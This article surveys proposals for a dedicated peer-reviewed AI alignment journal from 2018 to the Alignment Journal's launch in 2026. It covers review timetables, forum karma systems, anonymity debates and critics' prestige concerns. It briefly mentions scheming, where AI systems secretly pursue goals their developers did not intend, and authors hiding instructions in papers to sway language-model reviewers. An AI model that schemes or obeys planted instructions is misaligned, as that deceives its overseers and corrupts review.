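# Proposals for a peer-reviewed AI alignment journal

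## Where alignment research is published and what has been proposed

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend them to have. They publish at machine learning conferences, in philosophy and mathematics journals, on preprint servers and on internet forums. Since at least 2018, people in the field have argued over whether it should also have a dedicated peer-reviewed journal. Some have drawn up plans for one, while others have objected that it would be useless, premature or harmful. In October 2026, one such journal, the Alignment Journal, opened to submissions from anyone.

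Much of the argument depends on how academic publishing works, and machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) has different publishing practices from most other sciences.

### Editors, reviewers and deadlines

In peer review, an editor asks other researchers to assess a paper and uses their reports to decide whether to accept it, return it for revision or reject it. The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which covers AI systems that learn from rewards, have published a timetable for this process. The editors-in-chief take up to a week to choose an editor who knows the paper's topic. That editor has two weeks to find reviewers, who then have three weeks to write their reports, looking mainly at whether the work is technically correct and whether the evidence supports the claims. The editor then has a week to make a recommendation, and the editors-in-chief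 have another week to approve it. The editors describe the eight-week total as a target, not a guarantee. They don't give a "revise" verdict, but researchers may correct a rejected paper and resubmit it, in some cases only after six months.

The Reinforcement Learning Journal followed the calendar of an annual conference until October 2026, so its editors have tried both conference deadlines and rolling submissions. A conference has one deadline a year, and its organisers assign all the reviewers at once and announce all the decisions at once. The editors write that, as a result, papers went to whichever reviewers were available, who were not always experts, and a paper could suffer because one reviewer failed to deliver or the discussion needed more time. The people in charge also changed every year. A journal with rolling submissions takes papers whenever they arrive and lets an editor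 choose reviewers for each one.

*An Alignment Journal: Features and policies* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, 2026) lists three advantages of conferences: people meet in person, submitting authors can also serve as reviewers, and a fixed deadline makes everybody work faster.

In most sciences, hiring, promotion and funding committees give more weight to a journal article than to a conference paper, but in machine learning the reverse is true. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), a proposal discussed at length below, describes the same pattern across computer science. Every recruiting process its author knew of looked at conference papers, and perhaps checked that the candidate had at least one journal article. Speed is much of the reason. One commenter on the proposal said that journal papers are often a year or more out of date when they appear, while preprints and conference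 talks let researchers build on each other's work sooner.

A venue's acceptance of a paper also signals its quality to people who can't judge the paper themselves, such as a hiring committee from another specialism. Another commenter on the 2021 proposal pointed out that this signal is only useful if those people already respect the venue. The commenter's examples of respected venues were NeurIPS and AAAI, two large annual AI conferences, and two established journals, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Some journals therefore do carry weight in the field, although most people don't turn to them first.

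A venue is archival if its published version is the permanent version of record and the authors may not publish the same work again elsewhere. This rule is somewhat flexible. The Alignment Journal is archival, for example, but *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026) allows authors to submit a conference paper that they have substantially extended, for instance with new theoretical results. Restoring proofs that they had cut from the conference version would not be enough. Workshops, the smaller meetings that often run alongside a conference, are generally not archival. Riedel and colleagues note that workshops don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers.

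### Preprints, private drafts and the Alignment Forum

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Most machine learning preprints go on arXiv, a free server. A preprint reaches readers at once because nobody has to accept it first, but its authors can't count on anyone reading it closely. Riedel and colleagues write that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most get little expert review, and that universities treat any review they do get as informal.

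Alignment researchers have also long shared drafts privately. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* reports that, in its author's experience, the only real review by people who knew the subject took place in private Google documents. Outsiders could at best guess at that review from the names in the acknowledgements.

Forums are public and allow replies. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, hosts a great deal of alignment writing, and in 2018 its developers built a second site for specialists, the AI Alignment Forum. On 29 October, Habryka (2018) announced in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the site was leaving open beta and would replace an older forum that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, had maintained for two years. Only members, who numbered between 50 and 100 at launch, could post directly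 to the new forum. Everything they posted there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment, and members could promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the AI Alignment Forum.

The Forum sorts work by votes. Each post and comment has one "karma" score from all readers and another from Forum members only. A LessWrong user whose writing is often promoted to the Forum and earns enough karma from members is automatically referred to the moderators as a candidate for membership. All of this happens openly after publication, and no editor commissions reviews or decides whether a post may appear.

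The Forum's developers wrote in their founding statement that the field needed to coordinate many researchers at many organisations, with very different approaches, and to arrive at common standards and methods. Two decades earlier, they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal for this. Now that the internet existed, they thought a forum was more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They were using "peer-review" in a looser sense than a journal editor would.

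### The open-access idea of March 2018

A proposal for a journal had already appeared on LessWrong seven months before that launch. On 23 March 2018 Gordon Seidoh Worley published a short post there to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing: Worley (2018), *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*. ("AI safety" is the broader term, and takes in alignment along with other ways of preventing harm from AI. "Open access" means free for anyone to read.) Worley gave five reasons in favour, among them visibility for the field, reviewers who worked in it, and a respectable place to publish for researchers who needed one for their careers. The post then gave five reasons against:

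- There are plenty of journals already.
- Preprints are good enough.
- Journals waste time signalling a quality that readers can usually judge from the article itself.
- Someone could get most of the value by regularly publishing a reviewed list of preprints and other articles on AI safety.
- Reviewing and editing take up the time of people who could be doing research.

Worley expected the work to be "a little tedious" but not hard. Worley had a step-by-step guide to starting an open-access journal and estimated that the journal would need one to three volunteers at first, with professionals to follow if it succeeded.

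In the comments, one reader suggested leaving the articles on arXiv and building only the part that selected and discussed the best of them, so that the papers would still be available if the journal failed. Another reader pointed out that this is called an overlay journal, which reviews and certifies papers already hosted on a preprint server. A different commenter wanted to widen the subject to all existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and thought the project would need much more than volunteers: the backing of an established institution such as MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an experienced full-time scientific editor, and money. Worley offered to lead the project if people thought it valuable, but was short of time and invited anyone keener to take it on.

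### The Journal of AI Alignment, January 2021

By January 2021 there was still no such journal, and *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* proposed one again in far more detail. The author complained that alignment papers rarely got reviews from people who cared about alignment, and that the existing reviewed papers were scattered. The author called the hypothetical journal the Journal of AI Alignment (JAA), and preferred a journal to a conference because researchers could submit all year round and nobody would have to organise a meeting.

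The author based JAA's editorial board on a plan by the Alignment Forum's developers to appoint a moderator from each of the main research organisations. JAA would have one editor from each big lab and perhaps some independent researchers. An editor would send each submission to reviewers, at least one of whom would probably come from a different part of alignment research, to judge the paper with some distance. Authors and reviewers would then discuss the paper, with the editor moderating, until it was accepted or rejected.

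Besides submitting the paper, authors would have to explain why the research was useful for aligning AI systems. They would also have to write a separate document on the submission's information hazards, which are the ways that true information can do harm by spreading. For instance, a safety paper might contain a technique that helps someone build a more dangerous system.

Nobody would be anonymous, and JAA would publish the reviews next to the paper, with both free to read. The author argued that anonymity is hard to keep in a small field because people guess who wrote what. Towards the end of a PhD, the author could identify the reviewers who knew enough to examine the author's papers in depth, because so few people did. The author conceded that a reviewer may be too polite to reject a bad paper by a friend or someone well known, but counted on reviewers being as candid as people on the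 Alignment Forum already were when they criticised each other without anonymity.

The author thought free access was a separate matter from information hazards, because paywalls don't protect a paper when sites such as Sci-Hub distribute pirated copies. Researchers who think their result is hazardous should therefore decide before publication to keep it off the internet entirely, whatever the journal's access policy.

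The post also discusses "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to produce papers to keep their jobs. The author blamed employers and funders for that pressure, and saw no big alignment institution explicitly pushing for publications. MIRI even kept its research private by default. The author reasoned that JAA would not add to this pressure as long as nobody made jobs or grants depend on publishing in it. Worley's plan, by contrast, had counted researchers' career needs among the reasons to have a journal. In response to the complaint that reviewing takes time from research, the author said that it takes much less time than mentoring newcomers and is a good way to find new ideas and collaborators.

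The author divided the work of setting JAA up into three tasks:

| Task | Who would do it | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how the journal should function | The community, starting in the post's comments | No estimate |
| Build the website, a paper template and a tool for submission and review | One person or a small team | Six months to a year ("a bit of a wild guess") |
| Run it: recruit reviewers, deal with authors, handle operations | An administrator | A part-time or full-time job |

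The author wanted to help with the first task and would gladly have reviewed papers, but did not want to spend time on the other two. In the post, the author appealed for someone else to run JAA, perhaps with a grant from a funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future.

Several readers pointed out that the field had discussed a journal before. Two linked to Worley's post, and there had been a long discussion on Facebook. The overlay model came up again, from a commenter who thought a journal was a bad idea but an overlay the least bad version of it. The author liked the suggestion because it might spare JAA a full-time administrator. The author also agreed that JAA should take extended versions of papers already accepted at conferences, so that researchers could publish in both. One reader, tired of reviewers who put the job off for months, proposed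 booking them all into a two-hour call to read the paper, clear up each other's confusions and finish the review. The author had been considering a two-week limit. Another reader pointed to eLife, a biology journal that reviews only papers already available as preprints and publishes the reviews, and thought LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts should count as preprints.

### The announcement of 2026

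Five years passed before a team announced a journal with funding for its first year. In early 2026, managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel published *An Alignment Journal: Coming soon* (2026) on LessWrong, describing an academic journal "in incubation" that would begin with foundational, mostly theoretical research, pay its reviewers and publish a reviewer's guide with each accepted paper. A reply to a reader's question gave April as the earliest date for the first submissions.

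On 7 April the team posted a list of tentative features and policies and asked for comments. In September the editors named their board and began inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal: Our Approach and Related Projects* that anyone could now submit a paper. The JAA plan was written in the hope that a stranger would run it, whereas MacKinlay and Riedel chose to run their journal themselves and expect to hand it over eventually to operations staff and an editor-in-chief.

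## The case for a dedicated journal

Supporters of a dedicated journal hope it will get alignment papers better criticism, help outsiders recognise good work, and give authors a publication that counts towards their careers. The 2021 proposal put better criticism first. The founders of the Alignment Journal want all three.

### Better criticism

*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* began with papers that big conferences are reluctant to accept. Its examples included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about trained systems that end up pursuing objectives of their own, and *Logical Induction*, about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The author guessed that if an alignment paper got into NeurIPS, its reviewers would mostly discuss its short-term relevance to machine learning. He or she asked readers to correct this guess if it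 was wrong.

A post on the Alignment Forum is more likely to reach readers who know the subject, but the author found that it rarely drew comments as deep as a good review. One commenter explained that they would go months without reading the Forum while doing research, and afterwards had little motivation to write a detailed comment on a two-month-old post. The deepest criticism was in private documents, which don't help researchers who lack the right contacts. The author hoped that JAA's published reviews would make that kind of discussion public and get newcomers at least some feedback.

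Several readers doubted that peer review would deliver this. A physicist with a few peer-reviewed publications said that reviewers had made only one useful comment, which pointed out a typo in an equation. The physicist described the rest as gatekeeping and thought colleagues had the same experience. Another reader had published in specialist journals such as *Health Security* and found informal discussion of AI safety ideas more useful than those journals' reviews. I give the second report more weight because *Health Security* serves a narrow field, as JAA would have done.

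The author conceded that reviews might be slightly worse than private comments, but said they could come from people whom a paper's author would never have thought to ask. The author still expected reviews to be better than ordinary Forum comments, and cited the most useful feedback recently posted there, a review of a paper by the researcher Alex Turner. That review came out of an organised review process on LessWrong, so it is good evidence for asking a particular person to review a particular paper, but someone other than a journal editor could also do the asking.

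The physicist later partly changed their mind and thought that peer review "could be good if done right". Others had reported that it sometimes worked well in practice. The physicist could also imagine putting more effort into a review they were personally asked to write than into comments on a talk or blog post.

Another commenter thought the discussion was confusing quality control with the kind of feedback that advances a field. Academic peer review is mainly quality control, the commenter wrote, so the feedback it produces is narrow. The comments that advance a field are more like "maybe if you combine your X with this Y", and they tend to come up in private documents, comment threads and coffee breaks. If that's right, the physicist's experience is a problem for the 2021 proposal, which promised deep feedback, but not for a journal that checks proofs and shows readers which papers to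 trust.

Under the Alignment Journal criteria that MacKinlay and colleagues published in September, a paper must be correct and must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". Only someone who knows the field can judge that last criterion, and the 2021 author thought conference reviewers would rarely do so. To find suitable reviewers, the editors list papers under review on the journal's home page and let researchers nominate themselves. They hope to recruit people who want to read the paper, which they regard as a major advantage of forums. Reviewers are also poorly matched to papers in other fields, and the editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal gave this as a reason for abandoning their single annual deadline.

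### Credibility with outsiders

The 2021 author observed that people mostly found new alignment papers by following particular researchers and the Alignment Forum. The Forum has its own style of research, so someone who reads only the Forum will miss other work, such as much of what Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI produces. The author expected JAA to cover a wider range and to be a good place to send anyone who wanted an overview. One commenter replied that textbooks and non-technical introductions are usually better for that. The author thought the field had too few established ideas to fill a textbook, but another reader pointed out that psychology textbooks routinely present several incompatible theories.

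Outsiders also have to trust the research they find. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Krueger had also written that some established researchers thought people on LessWrong were very confident and knew very little. The article argues that peer review, credentials and years of training earn scientists public trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up this inherited legitimacy when they built their own institutions. It cites a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, but the survey is about scientists in general, so it is weak evidence of how much of that trust comes from peer review.

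Complaints from neighbouring fields are more specific. Some researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) don't engage with mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers criticised work on "scheming", which is when AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Most of the papers came from a small, tight-knit set of authors, who the critics feared would read too much into their results.

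A reviewer from outside the community might catch both kinds of mistake, while one from the same circle could easily share the author's assumptions. A journal's credibility therefore depends heavily on whom its editors ask to review. The founders of the Alignment Journal said they decided against a conference partly because they want to draw reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, not mainly from the people submitting papers. Like the JAA author, they wanted to work all year round without a meeting to organise, and they thought artificial deadlines could make reviewers careless.

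The founders compared the existing venues as follows:

| Venue | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Cover many disciplines; the best are thorough and have institutional legitimacy | Often unfamiliar with alignment; slow, expensive and conservative |
| Machine learning conferences | Some strong alignment papers; prestige; faster than journals | Favour short-term capabilities over conceptual understanding; rushed and weakly motivated reviewers; often no room for work beyond conventional computer science |
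| Workshops | Some high-quality alignment research | Poor filters; expensive to attend; no formal publication |
| Preprints, technical reports and forums | Very fast; deep scrutiny for a few papers | Uneven feedback that outsiders can't easily interpret; little reward for expert reviewers |

The founders add that workshop papers are of little use for explaining AI risks to the public, because science communicators prefer peer-reviewed research. Their comparison of publication venues rests on their own judgement, without data on acceptance rates or review quality, and they had a journal to promote. Still, other people's experience supports parts of it, such as the complaints about speed and about how conferences assign reviewers. The founders want their journal to combine the prestige of the conferences, the speed of online reports and the thoroughness of the best journals.

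In their October launch post, MacKinlay and colleagues explain how they expect the journal to do good, partly in terms of the economics of status and information. The managing editors had earlier described peer review as a public good. A careful review helps everyone deciding what to read, but the reviewer gets little for writing it, so researchers do too little reviewing. The journal therefore offers reviewers money and public credit. It also publishes a review summary with each accepted paper, because readers learn very little from the acceptance alone. The founders hope this will let funders and researchers in other fields identify the best alignment results without judging every paper themselves.

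One commenter on the 2021 proposal thought that any attempt to make alignment research prestigious would be self-defeating. The commenter argued that people who worry about existential risk often choose a subject because it is important and academia neglects it for lack of prestige. If the subject becomes respectable, academics will take it up, and the original researchers and their funders will typically move on. The commenter saw no easy solution and thought people should spend their energy elsewhere.

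Alignment has since become much more respectable. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. The field as a whole has plainly not emptied out, though the commenter could still be right about particular subjects within it. In that case, the journal would have helped get academics working on a neglected problem, which seems like a success.

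### Career credit

In The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a philosopher who openly doubts that journals are good guides to quality explains why students should pay attention to them anyway. Academics judge researchers by where they publish. These judgements are partly self-fulfilling, because people send what they think is their best work to the best journals, and some reviewers apply higher standards there. Academics may also think less of someone who doesn't even try to publish through peer review.

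That advice is for philosophers, and the Alignment Journal wants them among its authors. It welcomes work on moral philosophy, decision theory, statistics and statistical physics, among other topics. Academics in these fields probably have the most to gain, since their hiring committees are used to seeing journal articles. The journal will also have the standard article and author identifiers that universities look for. A machine learning academic has less to gain, and would do best to publish at a conference first and send the journal an extended version later.

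Newcomers without contacts might benefit too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer it was "so much easier" to deal with someone already known than with "a random person from the internet". A paper that had passed expert review would give an employer some evidence for judging a stranger, though Altair didn't say how much a publication would count.

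People who already work at AI companies or well-connected nonprofits have less to gain. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already, so researchers whose standing depends on attention on Twitter have less incentive to publish at a conference. When Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

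The Alignment Journal's draft payment scheme assumed a four-week deadline for reviews. That would help with Hobbhahn's complaint, but not much with Gleave's, because the intended readers would still have seen the preprint first. Some company researchers also face internal review before they can release a paper, which no journal can remove. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff scrutinizing papers, mostly for how they would look.

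All of this evidence comes from interviews and career advice. It suggests who might value a journal article, but it doesn't show whether one has ever changed a hiring decision in alignment. Finding that out would take hiring records, or at least a survey of the people who make the decisions.

### Time, hazardous results and anonymity

Reviewing is hard, usually unpaid work. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine learning conference, responded by condemning the practice and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use language models freely but hold them responsible for the result. The founders doubted that they could enforce a ban and thought it wiser to adapt.

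In 2021 the JAA author defended the time spent on reviewing as a fair exchange, provided nobody was overloaded, because researchers who review other people's papers get feedback on their own from someone besides their close collaborators. The founders of the Alignment Journal think the field should do more reviewing, with different researchers spending anywhere from none to a quarter of their working hours on it. They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper in reviewer payments reasonable, given that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. These payments would add between 1.5% and 6% to the cost of a paper, which is cheap if review catches serious mistakes or saves many people from reading the wrong papers. However, a scarce expert's time might still be better spent on research.

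The JAA author left it to researchers to withhold hazardous results, but conceded that a listing in an official-sounding journal could attract people who want to misuse them. The Alignment Journal requires nearly every submission to already be on a public preprint server, so its editors will rarely decide whether a result is released, though they can still draw attention to it.

The 2026 founders of the Alignment Journal disagree with the JAA author about anonymity. The JAA author wanted every review signed, and described an anonymous reviewer who was blocking a friend's paper. People in the lab thought it was obvious who the reviewer was, and that this person wanted to stop any alternative to their own research. The founders think confidential discussion is more honest and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from professional retaliation. In their experience, public review makes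 both sides more combative and defensive.

The founders tentatively propose, as a compromise, keeping reviewers anonymous during the discussion and publishing their names by default if the paper is accepted. Authors are not anonymous, because the required preprint carries their names. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unjustly get a good paper rejected without being identified, which is what the people in the author's lab suspected.

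### Whether the journal should matter for jobs

The JAA author's reply to the fear of "publish or perish" holds only while jobs and funding don't depend on the journal. But a publication that employers ignore doesn't help academics or newcomers who need publications to get hired. The author mostly avoided this conflict by arguing for better feedback rather than career benefits. But when a commenter worried that a narrow journal would hurt academic careers, the author replied that JAA might eventually do decently on measures of academic prestige.

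The Alignment Journal's founders can't rely on the same reply, because they want their journal to have the prestige of a top conference and they criticize workshops for not giving career credit. The pressure could appear without a formal rule from employers. If The Sooty Empiric is right about how academics judge one another, hiring committees will start drawing conclusions from the journal's name once it has a good reputation.

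The argument for signed reviews has the same weakness. The JAA author expected reviewers to criticise their friends and colleagues openly "as long as the incentives are right". That is easier to believe when little depends on the outcome. If a senior colleague could lose a grant over a rejection, a junior reviewer has good reason to be polite. The promise that nobody will be overloaded with reviews also gets harder to keep, because a journal that helps people get jobs will attract more submissions. The reply about information hazards is also slightly weaker, since an author who needs a publication has a motive to decide that the result is harmless.

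How bad this gets depends on how dominant the journal becomes. As long as many respected alignment researchers publish elsewhere, an accepted paper can help an unknown applicant, and not having one needn't count against anyone. That would change if employers expected every good alignment researcher to have a paper in the journal. The founders want to create a home for alignment research and complain that no existing venue has a strong claim to be its "canonical destination", so the more they succeed, the weaker the 2021 reply becomes.

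## The case for existing venues or reviewed forum posts

Critics in 2021 mostly worried about the opposite outcome, a journal that nobody respected. In the discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a commenter whom others called Ryan pointed out that acceptance only counts at a respected venue. Ryan named two venues that did little for AI safety: the journal *Futures* and AGI, a specialist venue for research on general AI. Ryan wrote that a new journal would by default have no more prestige than these two. Ryan thought that it was too early to found one, but that this might change within a few years.

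### Prestige and isolation

Ryan also thought the established venues were already becoming more open to safety work. Several conferences had added keywords for AI safety and trustworthiness. By Ryan's count, they and similar venues had published ten or so safety papers in the past year. Their authors would review under the same keywords next time, making later papers a little easier to publish. Some work was still very hard to publish, such as *Logical Induction* and *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposes that AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. Authors felt some pressure to write more conventional papers, which Ryan disliked but called "an acceptable cost for being in a high-prestige field".

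If conferences change in this way, a separate journal could hinder that change, because a conference that loses an alignment paper also loses a future reviewer who understands alignment. Another commenter feared that a journal would further isolate safety researchers from mainstream AI. The proposal's author responded by pointing to the plan to accept extended versions of conference papers.

The argument that conferences bring alignment work to the mainstream is a good one for papers they accept, but a journal takes nothing away by publishing papers they reject. A journal would do harm if it drew papers that could have got into NeurIPS but went to the journal because it was easier or friendlier. The Alignment Journal limits this by declining several kinds of work without review, including benchmark and dataset papers and tests of AI capabilities that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance,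 so people who do that work still need the conferences.

An overlay journal wouldn't solve the prestige problem, because people would still have to learn to respect its selections. It also wouldn't necessarily let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, since an overlay journal can be archival too.

Critics also thought journals were too slow. The author answered that in small fields that rely on arXiv, papers are already old news by the time of the conference, so it hardly matters if they are old news when a journal publishes them. The author also suspected that reviewers who get two months do all the work in the last week.

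One commenter agreed with Ryan about the timing and also argued that prestige drives the original researchers away from a neglected subject. But that argument counts at least as much against publishing at NeurIPS, which gives a paper more prestige than a new journal can.

### How open and how busy the venues are now

Ryan expected publication in mainstream venues to get easier fairly quickly. The founders of the Alignment Journal agree that conferences now publish some strong alignment papers, but in *An Alignment Journal: Coming soon* they describe foundational research as "commonly reported to be under-served by the current conference cycle". They blame this partly on a lack of suitable reviewers, but give no figures.

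Some of the obstacles have little to do with a venue's attitude to alignment. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post discussed below, gave four reasons why alignment researchers don't submit to peer-reviewed venues:

- A wait of about four months counts as good.
- Few reviewers know alignment, so they complain about side issues.
- Reviewers often put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept.

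A well-run journal could help with the first three, but the fourth is largely a matter of training. The same commenter said PhD students spend much of their first year or two learning to write such papers, and thought a lot of that practice was useful in itself. An independent researcher replied that the gap felt too large to cross without a collaborator or teacher.

Existing venues are also getting more crowded. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a natural place for some of the more mathematical alignment work. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in previous years. The number rose even though the organisers had limited authors to five submissions each, put the submissions online under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining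 the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

STOC is not a machine learning conference, so this is only indirect evidence about NeurIPS or AAAI. But machine learning conferences are experimenting with AI in reviewing. The Alignment Journal's survey of other venues mentions a trial of AI reviewers at AAAI 2026 and a study of feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference.

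Overload weakens the case for relying on existing venues, because hurried reviewers are probably worst at judging papers on subjects they don't know. But a new journal could also receive too many submissions. The founders of the Alignment Journal don't expect this at launch but think it may become a bigger problem as the journal grows.

### What happened to other new journals

Ryan's claim about prestige is partly a prediction about how new journals fare, and people on both sides have offered examples.

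One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss a paper because it had appeared at the AGI conference. Others had described AGI as somewhere to send work that couldn't get into "a real conference". The commenter deliberately didn't name them. Ryan's other warning was the *Journal of Causal Inference*, which is associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It had drawn some criticism on Twitter, even though Ryan thought its field was somewhat more advanced than AI safety. The remarks about AGI suggest that a weak venue can count against a paper. The criticism of the journal is weaker evidence, since almost any journal will have a few critics there and Ryan didn't say what they objected to.

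The most encouraging precedents come from physics. The founders of the Alignment Journal call *Quantum* probably the most successful new physics journal of the past 20 years and put *SciPost Physics* second. *Quantum* is an arXiv overlay journal that is about ten years old. According to a commenter who has reviewed for it, volunteers run it and authors pay about $700, which the journal waives for almost anyone who asks. The commenter said the papers it sent out for review were of reasonable quality, apparently because its editors reject the bad ones first, and offered this as evidence that such a journal needn't be swamped with junk. *SciPost Physics* lists the papers under review and invites any researcher to send in a report.

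These journals show that a new venue can earn respect without a large publisher or high fees, but not how often that happens, because the founders picked them for their success. A fair test would include all the journals physicists started in the same period. Physicists also already cared about journal articles, while many of the Alignment Journal's potential authors work in a field where conferences matter more.

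*Distill*, an online machine learning journal, is a closer comparison. Its founders believed that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles suffered because people didn't see them as "real scientific publications", and hoped that publishing them in a journal would give authors academic credit. The Alignment Journal's founders have similar hopes for theoretical alignment work. In 2021 *Distill*'s editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They explained that volunteers ran the journal and that the team was struggling with burnout.

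A journal can attract good work and still stop publishing because running it is too much work. The founders of the Alignment Journal have taken some steps to avoid this. They don't plan to support interactive articles, which they think take too much effort for a modest benefit, and they were prepared to launch with plain PDFs. They have paid staff and pay reviewers, partly so that experts who doubt the new journal won't feel they are wasting their time. But they said they would not pay the editors, who could still end up with too much work, as happened at Distill.

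The founders take the danger of low prestige seriously too. When a reader asked in the comments on *An Alignment Journal: Coming soon* whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, the reply was that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". The reply also conceded that a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless. Ryan accepted the same pressure towards conventional papers as a drawback of publishing at NeurIPS. A new journal may have to be especially cautious because it has no reputation yet.

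### The four conditions of 2021

Ryan expected the balance to change in 18 months to three years, so by early 2024 at the latest. When the author of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* asked for specifics, Ryan gave four conditions and said they should mostly be true before anyone started a journal:

1. The AI safety field publishes 3 to 10 times as many papers a year as the causal inference field did in 2021.
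2. About three "highly aligned" tenured professors at top-10 universities, and about three "mostly-aligned" ones with around 10,000 citations, want to edit the journal.
3. More than 20 great papers a year can't get into other top AI journals. Ryan guessed that the number in 2021 was about two.
4. There is more than a 20% chance that another group will create a similar but worse journal within the next three years.

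Ryan called this a current picture, not a guaranteed trigger, and expected to learn more.

Checking the first condition would require counting both fields' papers, and the result would depend heavily on how one defines AI safety. Counting every paper on making language models refuse harmful requests would give a very different total from counting only the theoretical work that the Alignment Journal is meant to publish. Applications to the MATS training programme have risen roughly twentyfold, which suggests that interest in the field has grown, but people can apply without publishing anything.

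The second condition is the easiest to check and looks close to being met. The Alignment Journal's senior editors include Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT; and Andrew Saxe, a professor at University College London. Vince Conitzer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, is an adviser, so he will not normally handle papers and a strict count would exclude him. It might also exclude others, since not all associate professors at MIT have tenure and rankings differ on the top ten. The editors' biographies don't give citation counts, and "highly aligned" is a matter of opinion.

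Tenure may also be the wrong measure of an editor's standing. Another senior editor, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, left the equivalent of a tenured post to lead research at the alignment organisation Timaeus. The condition was meant to ensure that the journal had editors whom other academics respect, and a lack of such editors no longer seems to be a serious problem.

The third condition matters most, because a journal adds little if good papers can already get into good venues. The founders say there is a gap but don't say how many papers it affects. Submissions to the journal alone won't show this, since some authors will choose it over a conference that would have accepted their paper. The editors could ask authors where they had previously submitted their papers and publish the totals, but somebody would still have to decide which of the rejected papers were great.

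The fourth condition is a forecast, so one outcome can't prove it right or wrong. In 2021 a reader worried that the commercial publisher Elsevier might start a closed-access alignment journal first. The author doubted that Elsevier could find editors or papers, because most alignment researchers come from computer science, where people have long pushed for open access. Three years after Ryan's comment, there was still no funded alignment journal. But anyone who considered starting one in late 2023 would have had a competitor within three years. It is impossible to say whether that competitor is worse than the journal they would have made.

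Ryan's timeframe has therefore passed, and at least the second condition is much closer to being met. There is too little evidence for the first and third to say that the conditions are now "mostly" true.

### Reviewing forum posts

Other people accepted that alignment research needed better review but didn't think it needed a journal. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* drew early criticism, and its author responded with a smaller scheme for the Alignment Forum. Researchers would sign up as reviewers, and anyone who wanted their post reviewed would spend a token. An administrator would choose the reviewer, who would summarise the work, explain its strengths and problems and suggest new ideas. The reviewer would earn a token once the administrators approved the review.

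Established members might start with a few tokens, while newcomers could earn one by writing a clear explanation of existing research. Three tokens might buy personal mentoring. The commenter who raised AGI's poor reputation was interested enough to try this as an experiment. The scheme would give newcomers feedback and reward reviewers in kind, but an employer would learn only that somebody had reviewed the post.

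In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried a simpler approach. They asked for suggestions, chose posts and reviewed them in depth as a team, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. They first reviewed a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. In the comments on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo thanked them but objected that they had wrongly taken his argument to depend on that much computing power becoming available soon, which he didn't believe would happen. He was arguing that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough for transformative AI, people should also think it more likely that a much smaller increase would be enough.

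One reviewer admitted to misreading a key sentence but still disagreed, arguing that showing what you could do with 10^12 dollars doesn't establish what you could do with 10^6. A long technical exchange about probability followed. The public format worked well here because readers could see the mistake, the correction and the remaining disagreement. But anyone who read only the review would have picked up the reviewer's misreading. A journal editor would have tried to get it corrected before publication.

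The second review came out in June 2021 and covered Abram Demski's research agenda on how AI systems could learn human norms. Jérémy Perret wrote it, with the approval of the other two, and warned readers that his perspective would probably bias it. The review criticised Demski's main example, suggested moving a technical section to a separate post and noted that the agenda didn't argue that its goals were critical for safety. It seems to have been the last in the series, and the team doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it stopped. The workload may have been part of the reason, as three people worked on each review.

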